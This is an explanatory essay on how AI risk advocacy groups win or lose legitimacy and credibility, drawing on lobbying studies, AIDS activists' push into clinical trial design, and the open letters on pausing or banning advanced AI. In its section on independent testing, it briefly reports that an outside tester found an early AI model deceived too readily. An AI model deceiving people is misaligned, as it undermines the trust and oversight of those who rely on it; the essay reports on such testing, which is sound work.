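# Legitimacy and Credibility: How AI Risk Advocates Without Industry Power Gain and Lose Influence

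## What legitimacy and credibility are, and why groups without industry power need them

AI risk advocates are people and organisations that campaign about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Many focus on existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. They ask governments for safety testing, licensing or a halt to the training of the most powerful systems. The companies that build those systems have industry power, which is influence that comes from money, technical knowledge, jobs, investment and access to officials. Most advocates have little of this power, so their influence depends on whether other people believe them and accept their right to be heard.

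Legitimacy is an audience's view that a group is a proper participant whose demands deserve a hearing. Credibility is the separate belief that a speaker knows the subject and is telling the truth about it. Both depend on the audience, so a group can have plenty with one audience and none with another. For example, a hunger strike that impresses students may end a group's chances of meeting a minister.

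### Legitimacy

The sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, reviewed a large and scattered literature on organisations and sorted legitimacy into three forms.

Pragmatic legitimacy comes from the audience's self-interest. If a legislator must vote on an AI bill next week and their staff do not understand how companies train AI models, the legislator has a selfish reason to meet with any group that can explain it in ten minutes.

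A group has moral legitimacy when its audience thinks it is right for the group to speak. For example, a committee may hear from parents who believe a chatbot harmed their child, even if they can offer it no votes or technical help.

A group has cognitive legitimacy when people can make sense of it and, at the extreme, take it for granted. When a government calls a meeting on AI policy, hardly anyone asks why the AI companies are there. A group warning that AI might cause human extinction has a harder time, because many officials can only think of that warning as science fiction.

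A group can lose one form of legitimacy by gaining another. Advocates who soften their demands to stay useful to officials may lose the moral approval of their own supporters. A protest that supporters admire may make the group hard for civil servants to understand.

### Credibility

Credibility has two parts, expertise and trustworthiness, and a listener may see one in a speaker but not the other. An AI company's chief scientist knows more about the company's models than almost any outsider, but has a salary and shares that depend on how the public sees those models. A volunteer protester has no such stake but may be unable to explain how a language model works.

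Critics have attacked both the legitimacy and the credibility of AI risk advocates. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff's history of the field's charities, records the complaint that only a minority of people at two founding institutes, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had backgrounds in technical AI research, so their concepts might not fit real systems.

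Critics who doubt that advocates are trustworthy question their motives. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, observed that the public has often discredited earlier technology sceptics once it realised they were protecting their own interest in the status quo. He thought AI safety advocates were less vulnerable to this because they include AI developers, who understand the technology best and would lose most from onerous rules. But closeness to industry can also create suspicion. Campos and Schiff note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to his institute's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who then became DeepMind's first investor. Someone who already distrusts the field could take this history as a sign that the warnings help to sell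 AI.

A person or group can also have credibility without legitimacy, or the reverse. Legislators may believe everything an AI company's engineers tell them about a model and still think the company has no legitimate role in writing the rules that will bind it. The same legislators may fully accept a bereaved parent's right to testify but doubt her account of how the chatbot works.

### Costly signals

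If listeners suspect that a speaker is insincere, the speaker gains little by insisting. A costly signal can help. This is an act, such as resigning from a well-paid job, that people believe because an insincere person would be unlikely to make the sacrifice.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much difference it makes when a speaker gives something up to make a claim. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a speaker really believes AI is a serious danger. Among 1,000 such speakers, 300 would believe it and 700 would not.

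Suppose the speaker says in an interview that AI is dangerous. This is easy to say, and 90% of believers and 80% of non-believers would say it. That makes 270 believers and 560 non-believers, so believers are about 33% (270/830) of the people who make the statement. They were 30% of the whole group, so the listener has learned almost nothing from the interview.

Now suppose the speaker resigns in protest, which 20% of believers would do but only 2% of non-believers. Then 60 believers and 14 non-believers would resign, so about 81% of those who resign (60 of 74) would be believers.

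How much an act changes the listener's estimate depends on the ratio between the rates at which believers and non-believers would do it. That ratio is 90 to 80 for the interview and 20 to 2 for the resignation. Most believers never resign, so staying in the job is weak evidence of insincerity and lowers the listener's estimate only from 30% to about 26%. Critics of a dramatic gesture are disputing how rarely non-believers would make it. If resigning brings fame, a book contract or a better job, more non-believers would resign. If their rate rose from 2% to 10%, the 81% would fall to about 46%.

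The 81% is only the probability that the speaker is sincere, and people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. If people were equally likely to fear AI whether or not the danger was real, proof that one of them was sincere should not change a listener's estimate of the danger. To conclude that she is probably right, the listener also needs some reason to think that her beliefs follow the facts. That depends on her expertise, and a sacrifice can only ease doubts about her honesty.

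### What industry has that advocates lack

More than half of the organisations active in American national politics represent business, according to an article in Boston Review. These organisations also bring more resources to each dispute. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) measured the resources of organisations that played a major part in Washington policy disputes between 1999 and 2002. AI risk organisations would fall under its category of "citizens groups".

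| Type of group | Average lobbying spending | Average campaign contributions | Average number of recent officials lobbying for it | Average number of high-level government allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business corporations | $1,048,320 | $970,788 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Trade associations | $1,261,465 | $446,487 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Unions | $475,559 | $4,265,099 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Citizens groups | $177,841 | $187,354 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

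The average citizens group spent about a sixth as much on lobbying as the average corporation and had fewer than half as many allies in the White House or the congressional leadership. Citizens groups also gave less money to candidates, partly because tax law bars charities that take tax-deductible gifts from doing so.

AI companies have other advantages that such figures leave out. They hold the models, so an official who wants to know what a system can do often has to ask the company that made it. They can promise to build a data centre in a region, or build it elsewhere. People in the industry also fund super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

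### Whether the richer side wins

The best-known evidence that wealth decides policy comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in federal policy, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and scored the balance of interest groups for and against the change. They then used regression to estimate the weight of each factor while holding the others fixed.

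In Gilens and Page's main results, which Bashir (2015) reprints in a critique, middle-income opinion on its own predicted policy with a weight of 0.64. When the model also included the affluent and interest groups, that weight fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page also concluded that business groups had more influence than groups with a mass membership.

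Bashir objects that the two income groups' opinions are too similar for the method to separate their influence. These opinions correlate at 0.94 in the raw data and at 0.78 after a correction for survey error. He generated artificial data with the same properties, set the true weight of middle-income opinion at about 0.4, and applied the original method. In more than a fifth of the trials, it estimated that weight as essentially zero. He also notes that the full model explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

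*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, bases its main analysis on counts of who got their way instead of regression. Majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle favoured. *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, by Enns, finds that even where the two groups' support diverges, policy ends up about where it would if officials had listened to the middle class and ignored the affluent.

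These replies seriously weaken the claim that ordinary citizens have no influence, but they do less to weaken the claim about organised groups, which matters more for AI risk advocates. Grossmann and Isaac (2022), in *Oligarchy or Class War?*, tested the claim about groups with better data. The original dataset covered only 3 of the 25 advocacy groups that policy historians rate as most influential, so they added the positions of 26 more, including the Sierra Club and the NAACP, and of party leaders. Business groups still had more influence. As they moved from united opposition to united support, a policy's estimated chance of adoption rose from 43% to 62%. Advocacy groups had a positive effect, but it was not statistically significant.

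This evidence is not conclusive. Grossmann and Isaac allow that causation could run the other way, because groups may take positions on policies that already look likely to pass. They also found that Democratic leaders tended to side with advocacy groups and that Democratic support predicted adoption, so advocacy groups may have some influence through the party. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), however, reported that historians credit advocacy groups with major laws more often than they credit business, except under Eisenhower, Reagan and George W. Bush. Historians' judgements are less rigorous evidence than a regression, but they concern the kind of big changes most AI risk advocates want.

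To study the question, Baumgartner and colleagues sampled organisations from lobbying disclosure reports, with the most active the most likely to be chosen. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with, which produced a list of 98 issues, some famous and most obscure. They interviewed more than 300 people, followed each issue for four years, and grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome on an issue into a "side", for a total of 214 sides.

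An organisation's resources predicted very little about its success, and no correlation between the two reached 0.10. The side that spent more on lobbying won on 52% of issues, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won on 47%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than five percent of the difference between success and failure.

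Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often work together. When telephone companies campaigned against a 3% excise tax, they paid for the whole effort and recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations to join it. A member of the coalition told the interviewers that "you have to put a human face on this." The companies wanted the legitimacy that the citizens groups could bring, though the campaign still failed. Another part is that a strong side tends to provoke a strong opponent. Only 19 of the 98 issues were badly lopsided. On those, money did seem to help defenders of existing policy, who kept it in place in six of the seven cases where they were the richer side. Richer challengers won a change in five of twelve.

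Existing policy had the larger advantage. After four years, 58 of the 98 issues had seen no change. This is probably the least welcome finding for AI risk advocates, because most of what they ask for is new law, while a company that opposes new law only needs policy to stay the same. It is somewhat encouraging that when policy did change, the change was large in 27 cases and modest in 13. Coalitions that included citizens groups also did respectably against business alone, winning seven of sixteen disputes, while unions won two of eleven.

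The position of the president's administration mattered much more than money. Sides defending existing policy had an estimated 88% chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. In one of the disputes, ACT UP, an AIDS activist organisation with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff, wanted manufacturers to be able to make generic AIDS drugs for Africa without paying licence fees. The pharmaceutical industry's trade association, one of the best-funded lobbies in Washington, opposed it. Congress dropped a provision allowing this from a trade bill, but President Clinton then put it into effect by executive order. Many other citizens groups supported ACT UP, which narrowed the gap in resources, but the drug companies still had more.

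Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tries to reconcile the two bodies of research. It argues that a small top tier of entrenched groups gets its way, while the total spending on each side of an issue cancels out. That would put newcomers at a disadvantage. But another result from Baumgartner and colleagues casts some doubt on this account. They counted how many organisations on each side appeared in *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies and found no relation to success.

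The finding that money matters little has limits too. A sample of the issues lobbyists are working on leaves out those nobody managed to raise, and existing policy already reflects earlier lobbying victories. The fieldwork is also old. *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, by Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, revisits the 98 issues to check whether the original conclusions still hold.

Still, the evidence suggests fairly clearly that an outside group needs people inside government to take up its cause. It will rarely outspend its opponents, and outspending them might not help much. An official who takes up the cause risks some of their reputation by relying on the group, so they will want to be sure that its facts are right and that it is well regarded.

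### The main groups

Five organisations appear repeatedly in disputes over AI risk. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, describes three of them in detail. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems and holds small, lawful protests. When the guide appeared, a former animal welfare activist led its American branch, and an AI safety researcher working on an Oxford doctorate led the British one. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because its own leaders would not allow illegal protest. Stop AI blocks office doors, and Reichstadter has gone on hunger strike. Neither founder is known for AI research. ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI startup Conjecture, avoids demonstrations and instead advertises and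 approaches legislators directly. Its link to Conjecture gives it some claim to technical knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, and the Center for AI Safety, which the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks co-founded, are best known for public statements in 2023 that drew on the standing of their signatories. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the Center's statement. Much of the wider field's money comes from donors in effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement.

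### Five questions to ask of a campaign

Groups that differ this much in method are hard to compare by reputation alone. The same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Who had to be convinced? A drug regulator, a member of parliament and a passer-by grant a hearing for different reasons.
2. What did the group offer as grounds for belief? It might be technical knowledge, the names of eminent scientists, personal experience of harm, large numbers of supporters or a sacrifice.
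3. What did it cost, and whom? A price that an insincere person would also happily pay proves little.
4. What followed? A meeting, a news story, a shift in opinion and a binding law are very different results, and campaigners have reason to present the smaller ones as the larger.
5. How good is the evidence that the campaign caused it? In Baumgartner and colleagues' sample, policy changed on 40 of 98 issues within four years, whoever was richer, so a change that merely comes after a campaign is weak evidence that the campaign worked.

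## AIDS activists who won a say in clinical trials

In the late 1980s, American AIDS activists picketed the agencies that tested and approved drugs. By the early 1990s, some of them sat on the committees that planned the tests, although most had no scientific training. The sociologist Steven Epstein interviewed the activists, researchers and officials involved. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) identifies four tactics that made scientists take the activists seriously, and *Impure Science* (Epstein, 1996) gives a longer history.

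Epstein uses the term "lay expertise" for technical competence that people without formal credentials acquire and get experts to recognise. In Wendel-Hummell and Coulter's *Interview with Steven Epstein*, he described it as a hybrid of the activists' own experience of living with HIV and the knowledge they took from the specialists they were criticising.

### From the street to the committee table

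The AIDS activist group ACT UP formed in New York in early 1987. Its first national target was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. About 1,500 activists protested at the agency's headquarters on 11 October 1988, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. Gregg Gonsalves, an ACT UP veteran who became an epidemiologist at Yale, recalled that "there was this narrative that the FDA was killing us" (Highleyman, 2021, *AIDS Activists Pave the Way*).

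Activists soon saw that faster approval would achieve little if few drugs reached the FDA. They turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a network of researchers who ran the publicly funded trials. The NIH was a harder target because, while the public could easily picture a regulator keeping pills from dying people, it took expertise to argue or judge whether a research network was testing the wrong drugs.

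The activists' programme, *A National AIDS Treatment Research Agenda*, demanded full voting membership on every body that made decisions about AIDS research. In late 1989 members of ACT UP New York's Treatment and Data Committee, which followed the research, crashed a meeting of the trials group. Officials offered them a separate advisory panel, but the activists held out for places on the committees that chose the studies. On 21 May 1990 a thousand people demonstrated at the NIH, and police arrested 82 of them.

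The activists were also on good terms with Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute in charge of the trials. Mark Harrington, a leader of the Treatment and Data Committee, later recalled a plan to warn Fauci over dinner about the protest. Fauci eventually opened all the group's meetings and gave each of 22 community representatives a seat on one of its committees. In return he wanted milder rhetoric. Epstein thinks the demonstrations helped make officials listen, but the activists could not make a detailed criticism of a trial by demonstrating.

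### Learning the language

Harrington had studied German art and film at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he found ACT UP. He stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, who joined in San Francisco, took home a roughly foot-high stack of papers on a single drug and understood none of it. After about ten readings she decided that medicine was a subculture with its own slang, like surfing.

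Their first efforts were often poor. Douglas Richman, a virologist in the trials group, said he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to the researchers, but he came to regard Harrington as a "very sophisticated important contributor". Fauci thought some activists had no idea what they were talking about and others were brilliant, "even more so than some of the scientists".

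Learning the science helped activists gain credibility partly because scientists could check their knowledge in conversation. A virologist can find out within minutes whether someone understands how HIV copies itself, but has no such way to check whether they are sincere. Scientists are also supposed to judge an argument on its merits. Lein went to meetings with a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, and researchers assumed she knew nothing until they heard her speak.

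The activists were outsiders to medicine, but they were not a cross-section of the public. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz surveyed 413 members of ACT UP New York and found that 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done some postgraduate study. Gay communities also had organisations, money and many professionals before the epidemic began. A poorer group with less schooling might have read the same papers and still not won a say in trials.

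### Speaking for the patients whom trials needed

A clinical trial needs patients who will join it and take only what the researchers prescribe, and AIDS patients had strong reasons to do neither. In one large trial of AZT, the first approved drug against HIV, researchers gave a placebo to 428 infected people without symptoms and expected the trial to run for several years. One man who learned he was on the placebo told a reporter that he was secretly taking an unapproved drug.

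Activists could tell researchers which rules patients would accept and which they would evade. They also published the newsletters that patients read when deciding whether to enrol. Epstein argues that this made it almost impossible for researchers to bypass the activists. The activists needed the researchers too, because they also wanted good trials.

Patients and their doctors even ran trials themselves. In May 1987, activists asked Fauci to recommend inhaled pentamidine, a drug for preventing the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. He refused because there were no data. Researchers at his institute had rated studying the drug a high priority that February, but they did not begin recruiting patients until June 1988. So the Community Research Initiative, founded by New Yorkers with AIDS and sympathetic doctors, tested the drug itself. San Francisco doctors ran another trial with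 money from the manufacturer and the University of California.

FDA staff inspected the New York group's methods and paperwork, and in 1989 the agency approved the drug. According to Epstein, it was the first drug the agency had approved solely on data from community-based research. This is probably the activists' clearest success, because they and their allies had produced evidence that a sceptical regulator checked and then relied on.

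The activists' claim to represent patients was weaker. Activists, people with AIDS and trial participants were overlapping groups, and the activists were more radical than most of the people they spoke for. Michelle Roland, an activist who went on to medical school, later said that she had never represented people with AIDS: "I represented activists."

### Joining a moral argument to a scientific one

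Early trials enrolled mostly white gay men. Black and Latino people made up 42% of American adults with AIDS but 20% of the trials group's participants. People who injected drugs accounted for 28% of cases and 11% of participants. Researchers had often excluded women who might become pregnant, for fear of harming a fetus or being sued.

Activists said that restricting who could join trials was unfair, because a trial was often the only way to get a promising drug. They also said it was bad science, because doctors would prescribe the drug to people unlike those in the trial. Researchers who dismissed the fairness argument as politics still had to answer the scientific one.

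The scientific argument had its limits. Fauci pointed out in 1994 that researchers could learn whether a drug acted against the virus by testing it only on residents of Park Avenue, but that they needed varied patients to learn how best to use it. Some of the excluded groups were also wary of trials. Many African Americans remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left black men with syphilis untreated.

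### Taking sides in the dispute over trial design

The activists' most technical argument drew on the work of Alvan Feinstein, a doctor and authority on clinical trials at Yale. In 1983 he described two schools of thought about what trials are for. The "fastidious" school wanted similar patients, strict entry rules and no other medicines, so that nothing except the drug could explain a difference between the groups. The "pragmatic" school wanted trials to resemble ordinary practice, with its mixture of patients and treatments, because doctors would have to use the results there. John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, came across the distinction in a book on ethics and passed it on to his readers.

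Strict trial rules could shut out patients who needed treatment and lead others to delay it. Terry Sutton had an eye infection that threatened to blind him, but researchers turned him away from a drug trial because he had already taken a different drug for the same infection. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible for a better trial later. "You only get to be a pure subject once," Sutton said in 1989, shortly before he died.

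Strict rules could also spoil the data they were meant to protect if patients broke them. Suppose that 20% of patients on a placebo die during a trial and that a drug cuts this to 10%. If everyone follows the rules, the gap between the groups is ten percentage points. Now suppose that 30% of the placebo group get the drug elsewhere and 20% of the treatment group stop taking it. Researchers normally count patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whatever they took. Deaths in the placebo group therefore fall to 17%, deaths in the treatment group rise to 12%, and the gap shrinks to five points. The number of patients a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the gap, so the trial would need about four times as many people.

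Looser rules also make the group more varied, which makes results noisier and can hide a benefit that only some patients get. But random assignment spreads earlier treatments about evenly between the groups, so admitting someone like Sutton need not favour either group. If looser rules bring in more patients and lead them to stop cheating, the trial may well give a better answer by the researchers' own standards.

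Many statisticians already thought so. In October 1990 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles in the same issue that supported much of the activists' case. In one, David Byar and other prominent biostatisticians called for flexible entry criteria and for patients to help plan trials. In the other, Thomas Merigan, a researcher in the trials group, argued that no participant should go without treatment for AIDS-related infections. Byar said that colleagues found his article unexciting because they already knew everything in it, and he replied that they had not been acting on it.

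### What changed, and who caused it

Researchers widened entry criteria and let participants keep taking more of their other medicines. The share of white people among the trials group's new recruits fell from 82% in the 1988 fiscal year to 56% in 1994, and the ratio of men to women fell from about 13:1 to about 5:1.

Patients also got drugs sooner. "Parallel track", or expanded access, let people with life-threatening illnesses take an experimental drug while its trials were still running. Accelerated approval let the FDA license a drug because it improved a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for survival, as long as the company completed further studies afterwards. For HIV, the marker was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys.

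Epstein makes one strong causal claim, that the FDA would not have accepted CD4 counts in 1991 without the activists. Elsewhere he also credits other causes. Some early-access procedures were already on the FDA's books. Opponents of regulation, including Vice President Quayle's Competitiveness Council, also wanted faster approval, and drug companies stood to profit from it. Many of the changes to trial design were standard in cancer research. He also says that activists cannot take all the credit for making trials more diverse.

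The participants still disagree about whether the activists made the FDA move faster. POZ's *Thirty Years Later AIDS Activists Seized Control Discuss Legacy* describes an anniversary event where the former FDA commissioner David Kessler seemed to suggest that the agency would have sped up without pressure from activists. Peter Staley of ACT UP objected that Kessler was leaving the activists out of the story and had not even mentioned parallel track, which ACT UP designed.

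We cannot observe the same period without ACT UP. Comparing countries might help, but Eric Feldman, who reviewed the book in *AIDS and Objectivity* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), complained that it gives almost no attention to events outside the United States. The book does include a useful comparison within the movement. Lay people also joined the argument over whether HIV causes AIDS, but they had much less influence on scientists there than they had over trials. Unlike trial researchers, laboratory researchers did not need their cooperation. This fits the idea that control over enrolment mattered, but it does not isolate that effect, because trials are also easier for newcomers to understand.

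### The price of becoming experts

As some activists mastered the science, they grew distant from the others. Elbaz described a divide in ACT UP New York between "lay expert" and "lay lay" activists. At a typical Treatment and Data meeting around 1990, a small core talked in acronyms while 20 or 30 others sat silently at the back.

The activist experts were mostly well-educated white men, so the divide over knowledge followed existing divides of race, gender and education. Women in ACT UP New York had to stage a sit-in to get a meeting with officials whom the men saw routinely. Some of them then proposed a six-month halt to all face-to-face meetings with the government. Harrington could not understand why anyone would give up access that the movement had spent years demanding. He and the core of his committee left to form the Treatment Action Group, which chose its own members. ACT UP's San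 Francisco chapter had already split, and the chapters in Chicago and Portland soon did too.

Activists who stayed outside lost access as well as colleagues. Jason Heyman said a prominent activist told him to leave a meeting of the community representatives, where he wanted to discuss alternative treatments. He thought the insiders had begun to block other activists' access to the establishment.

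Knowledge also changed what the insiders asked for. Garance Franke-Ruta, who joined ACT UP at 17, said that not knowing what was possible had sometimes let the group do the impossible. "The more we learned," she said, "the less we were able to ask for." Epstein finds "co-optation" too crude a term for this. The activists had learned how hard the problem was, and some of their earlier demands had been mistaken.

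### Second thoughts about early approval

The activists changed their minds most publicly about early approval. In 1990 a trial with 56 patients and no control group found that the drug ddC, taken with AZT, raised CD4 counts sharply. Underground laboratories began making ddC, and one activist estimated that as many as 10,000 Americans may have been taking it by late 1991. The FDA approved the combination in June 1992 based on CD4 counts. A community representative at the hearing that April recalled in Treatment Action Group's *TAG at 20* that the data were hard to interpret.

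The larger trial's results came out in 1993. Of the patients on AZT, 42% had become seriously ill or died, compared with 43% of those on ddC and 39% of those on both, and the differences were not statistically significant. The same year, a European trial called Concorde compared 877 people who started AZT before they had symptoms with 872 who waited. Starting early raised the marker, CD4 count, but did not improve survival. After three years, 92% of the early starters were alive, compared with 93% of those who waited.

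The Treatment Action Group concluded that faster approval had deprived patients of information about the drugs. Its *Access Versus Answers* argued that if companies did not finish their follow-up studies, accelerated approval could give people quick access to drugs that nobody knew how to use. When Hoffmann-La Roche developed a new kind of HIV drug, saquinavir, the group tried to discourage the FDA from inviting an early application. The group wanted a large, simple trial first, to see whether the drug delayed illness or death. Activists in San Francisco, who answered calls from patients desperate for new drugs, were furious.

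Later results confirmed that ddI, a related drug that the FDA had approved in 1991 on the strength of CD4 counts, did help patients, so early approval had not failed entirely. The Treatment Action Group wanted stricter conditions on early approval but never asked for it to end. Its members had also known the risk. David Barr, who helped to found the group, said before the ddI decision that they might discover a mistake within a year, but "the choice on the other side is no treatment". In The Nation's 2023 article *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of ACT UP wrote that activists had quickly realised access alone would not save them and had turned to biostatisticians to learn how to judge the evidence.

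### What AI risk advocates control

Trial researchers could not do their work if patients stayed away, whereas an AI company can train and release a model whether or not PauseAI or ControlAI cooperates. AI companies need customers, but no AI risk group can plausibly claim to speak for chatbot users or tell them to stop. The companies also need skilled researchers, some of whom share the advocates' fears, but those researchers decide for themselves whether to quit.

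Independent testing may be the nearest equivalent to enrolment. A company has an interest in saying its own model is safe, so an outside tester can make the claim more believable. In 2025 Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised against releasing that version because it deceived too readily. Anthropic published the advice and released a later version.

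Anthropic took Apollo's outside technical work seriously, but Apollo's bargaining position is much weaker than the patients' was. Its staff are professional researchers, and they could test the model because Anthropic let them. A company can choose a different tester or none, whereas AIDS researchers could not find other people with AIDS who had never heard of the activists. A law requiring independent tests before release would make the two cases more alike, because companies would then need someone else's agreement.

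The other three tactics are easier to copy. Much AI research is public, and anyone with enough computing power can examine downloadable models. AI scientists already disagree about how dangerous the technology is and how to test it, so an advocate can support one side of that dispute. Advocates can also raise moral and technical objections to the same practice. If a company tested a chatbot's safety only in short English conversations, it would be neglecting everyone who uses the product differently, and its results would provide little evidence about what happens to them.

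This approach works better for some demands than others. AIDS activists and researchers both wanted drugs that worked, but they argued about how to find them. An advocate who wants better safety tests may likewise share a goal with an AI developer. But learning the science will not remove the conflict between a developer and an advocate who wants it to stop training its most powerful models.

Trial results that arrived within a few years also helped to settle the AIDS disputes. Concorde and the ddC trial gave both sides evidence to argue from, and some activists changed their position because of it. Advocates who warn about present-day deception in AI models can cite similar tests, but those who warn of human extinction have no trial that could show an official within three years whether they were right.

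## Open letters signed by scientists

Officials cannot test a prediction that AI will escape human control, but they can easily find out who believes it. Two advocacy organisations made use of this by publishing three open letters signed by eminent scientists between March 2023 and October 2025. With each letter, they changed what they asked for and whom they asked to sign.

### A six-month pause

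In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that the pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the main developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly.

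Early signatories included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell, a leading AI professor at Berkeley, according to Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs*. The Canadian institute Mila publicised the signature of its founder, Yoshua Bengio, in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, a top prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. The number of signatories later reached 31,810.

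No lab paused, and no government forced one to. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, points out that none of the executives who signed followed the plan. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, that July. A pause hurts whoever stops first, so an executive could sincerely want one for everybody and still refuse to pause alone. But an executive could also sign while confident that no pause would happen, so the signature is weak evidence of sincerity.

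Many of the 37 signatories later interviewed about the letter had neither expected nor wanted the pause it demanded, and extinction was not their main worry. They hoped to push regulators to act faster, or to give developers an excuse to slow down. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) opens with a warning that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

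A year later, the institute's executive director made a more modest claim in *The Pause Letter*, that the letter had started a global debate about whether to halt the largest AI projects (Aguirre, 2024).

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which did not call for any specific action. It states that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

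The Center wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A researcher who privately fears extinction may keep quiet because she expects her colleagues to laugh. If she sees Hinton's name on a public list, and knows that her colleagues have seen it too, she can raise the subject at less risk to her reputation. The statement could therefore lead researchers to speak more openly even if it changed no one's mind about AI.

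Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed the Statement on AI Risk. They included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The pause letter had called on those companies to give up six months of work. The statement required nothing of them, which probably helps explain why their leaders signed it.

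Officials took up the subject within months. *Big bang, low bar* describes discussions of existential risk in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words in a speech. According to Kayser-Bril, seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had written in the United States. Because the statement proposed no policy, she could endorse it without committing to any limit on the companies.

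The sentence was also easy for the public to accept. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, which Kestin and Soares cite, 70% agreed with it. In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed. Neither figure measures how much people would give up to reduce the risk.

### A ban, and a much wider list of names

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

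Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed again. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also listed five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, two evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. By August 2026 the statement had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

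Celebrities can bring attention that scientists cannot. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* notes that many Americans cannot name any living scientist. Headlines about the launch led with famous supporters. The Reuters headline was *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (Dastin, 2025). Transformer, whose publisher receives donations from the institute, used *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

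The statement called for public consent as well as scientific agreement. Prince Harry's opinion is not evidence about whether engineers can control a superintelligent machine, but people don't need training in computer science to say whether they consent. Because both Bannon and Rice signed, the demand was also harder to dismiss as partisan.

A wider coalition makes it harder to agree on what the text means. The headline of the institute's press release announced a call for a prohibition, but in the same release Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it would simply require adequate safety measures.

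The institute also weakened its case by overstating its poll. In the poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which would count everyone unsure, or wanting only light regulation, as an opponent of the race. The 64% was already a strong result, and a hostile reader could easily find the mistake.

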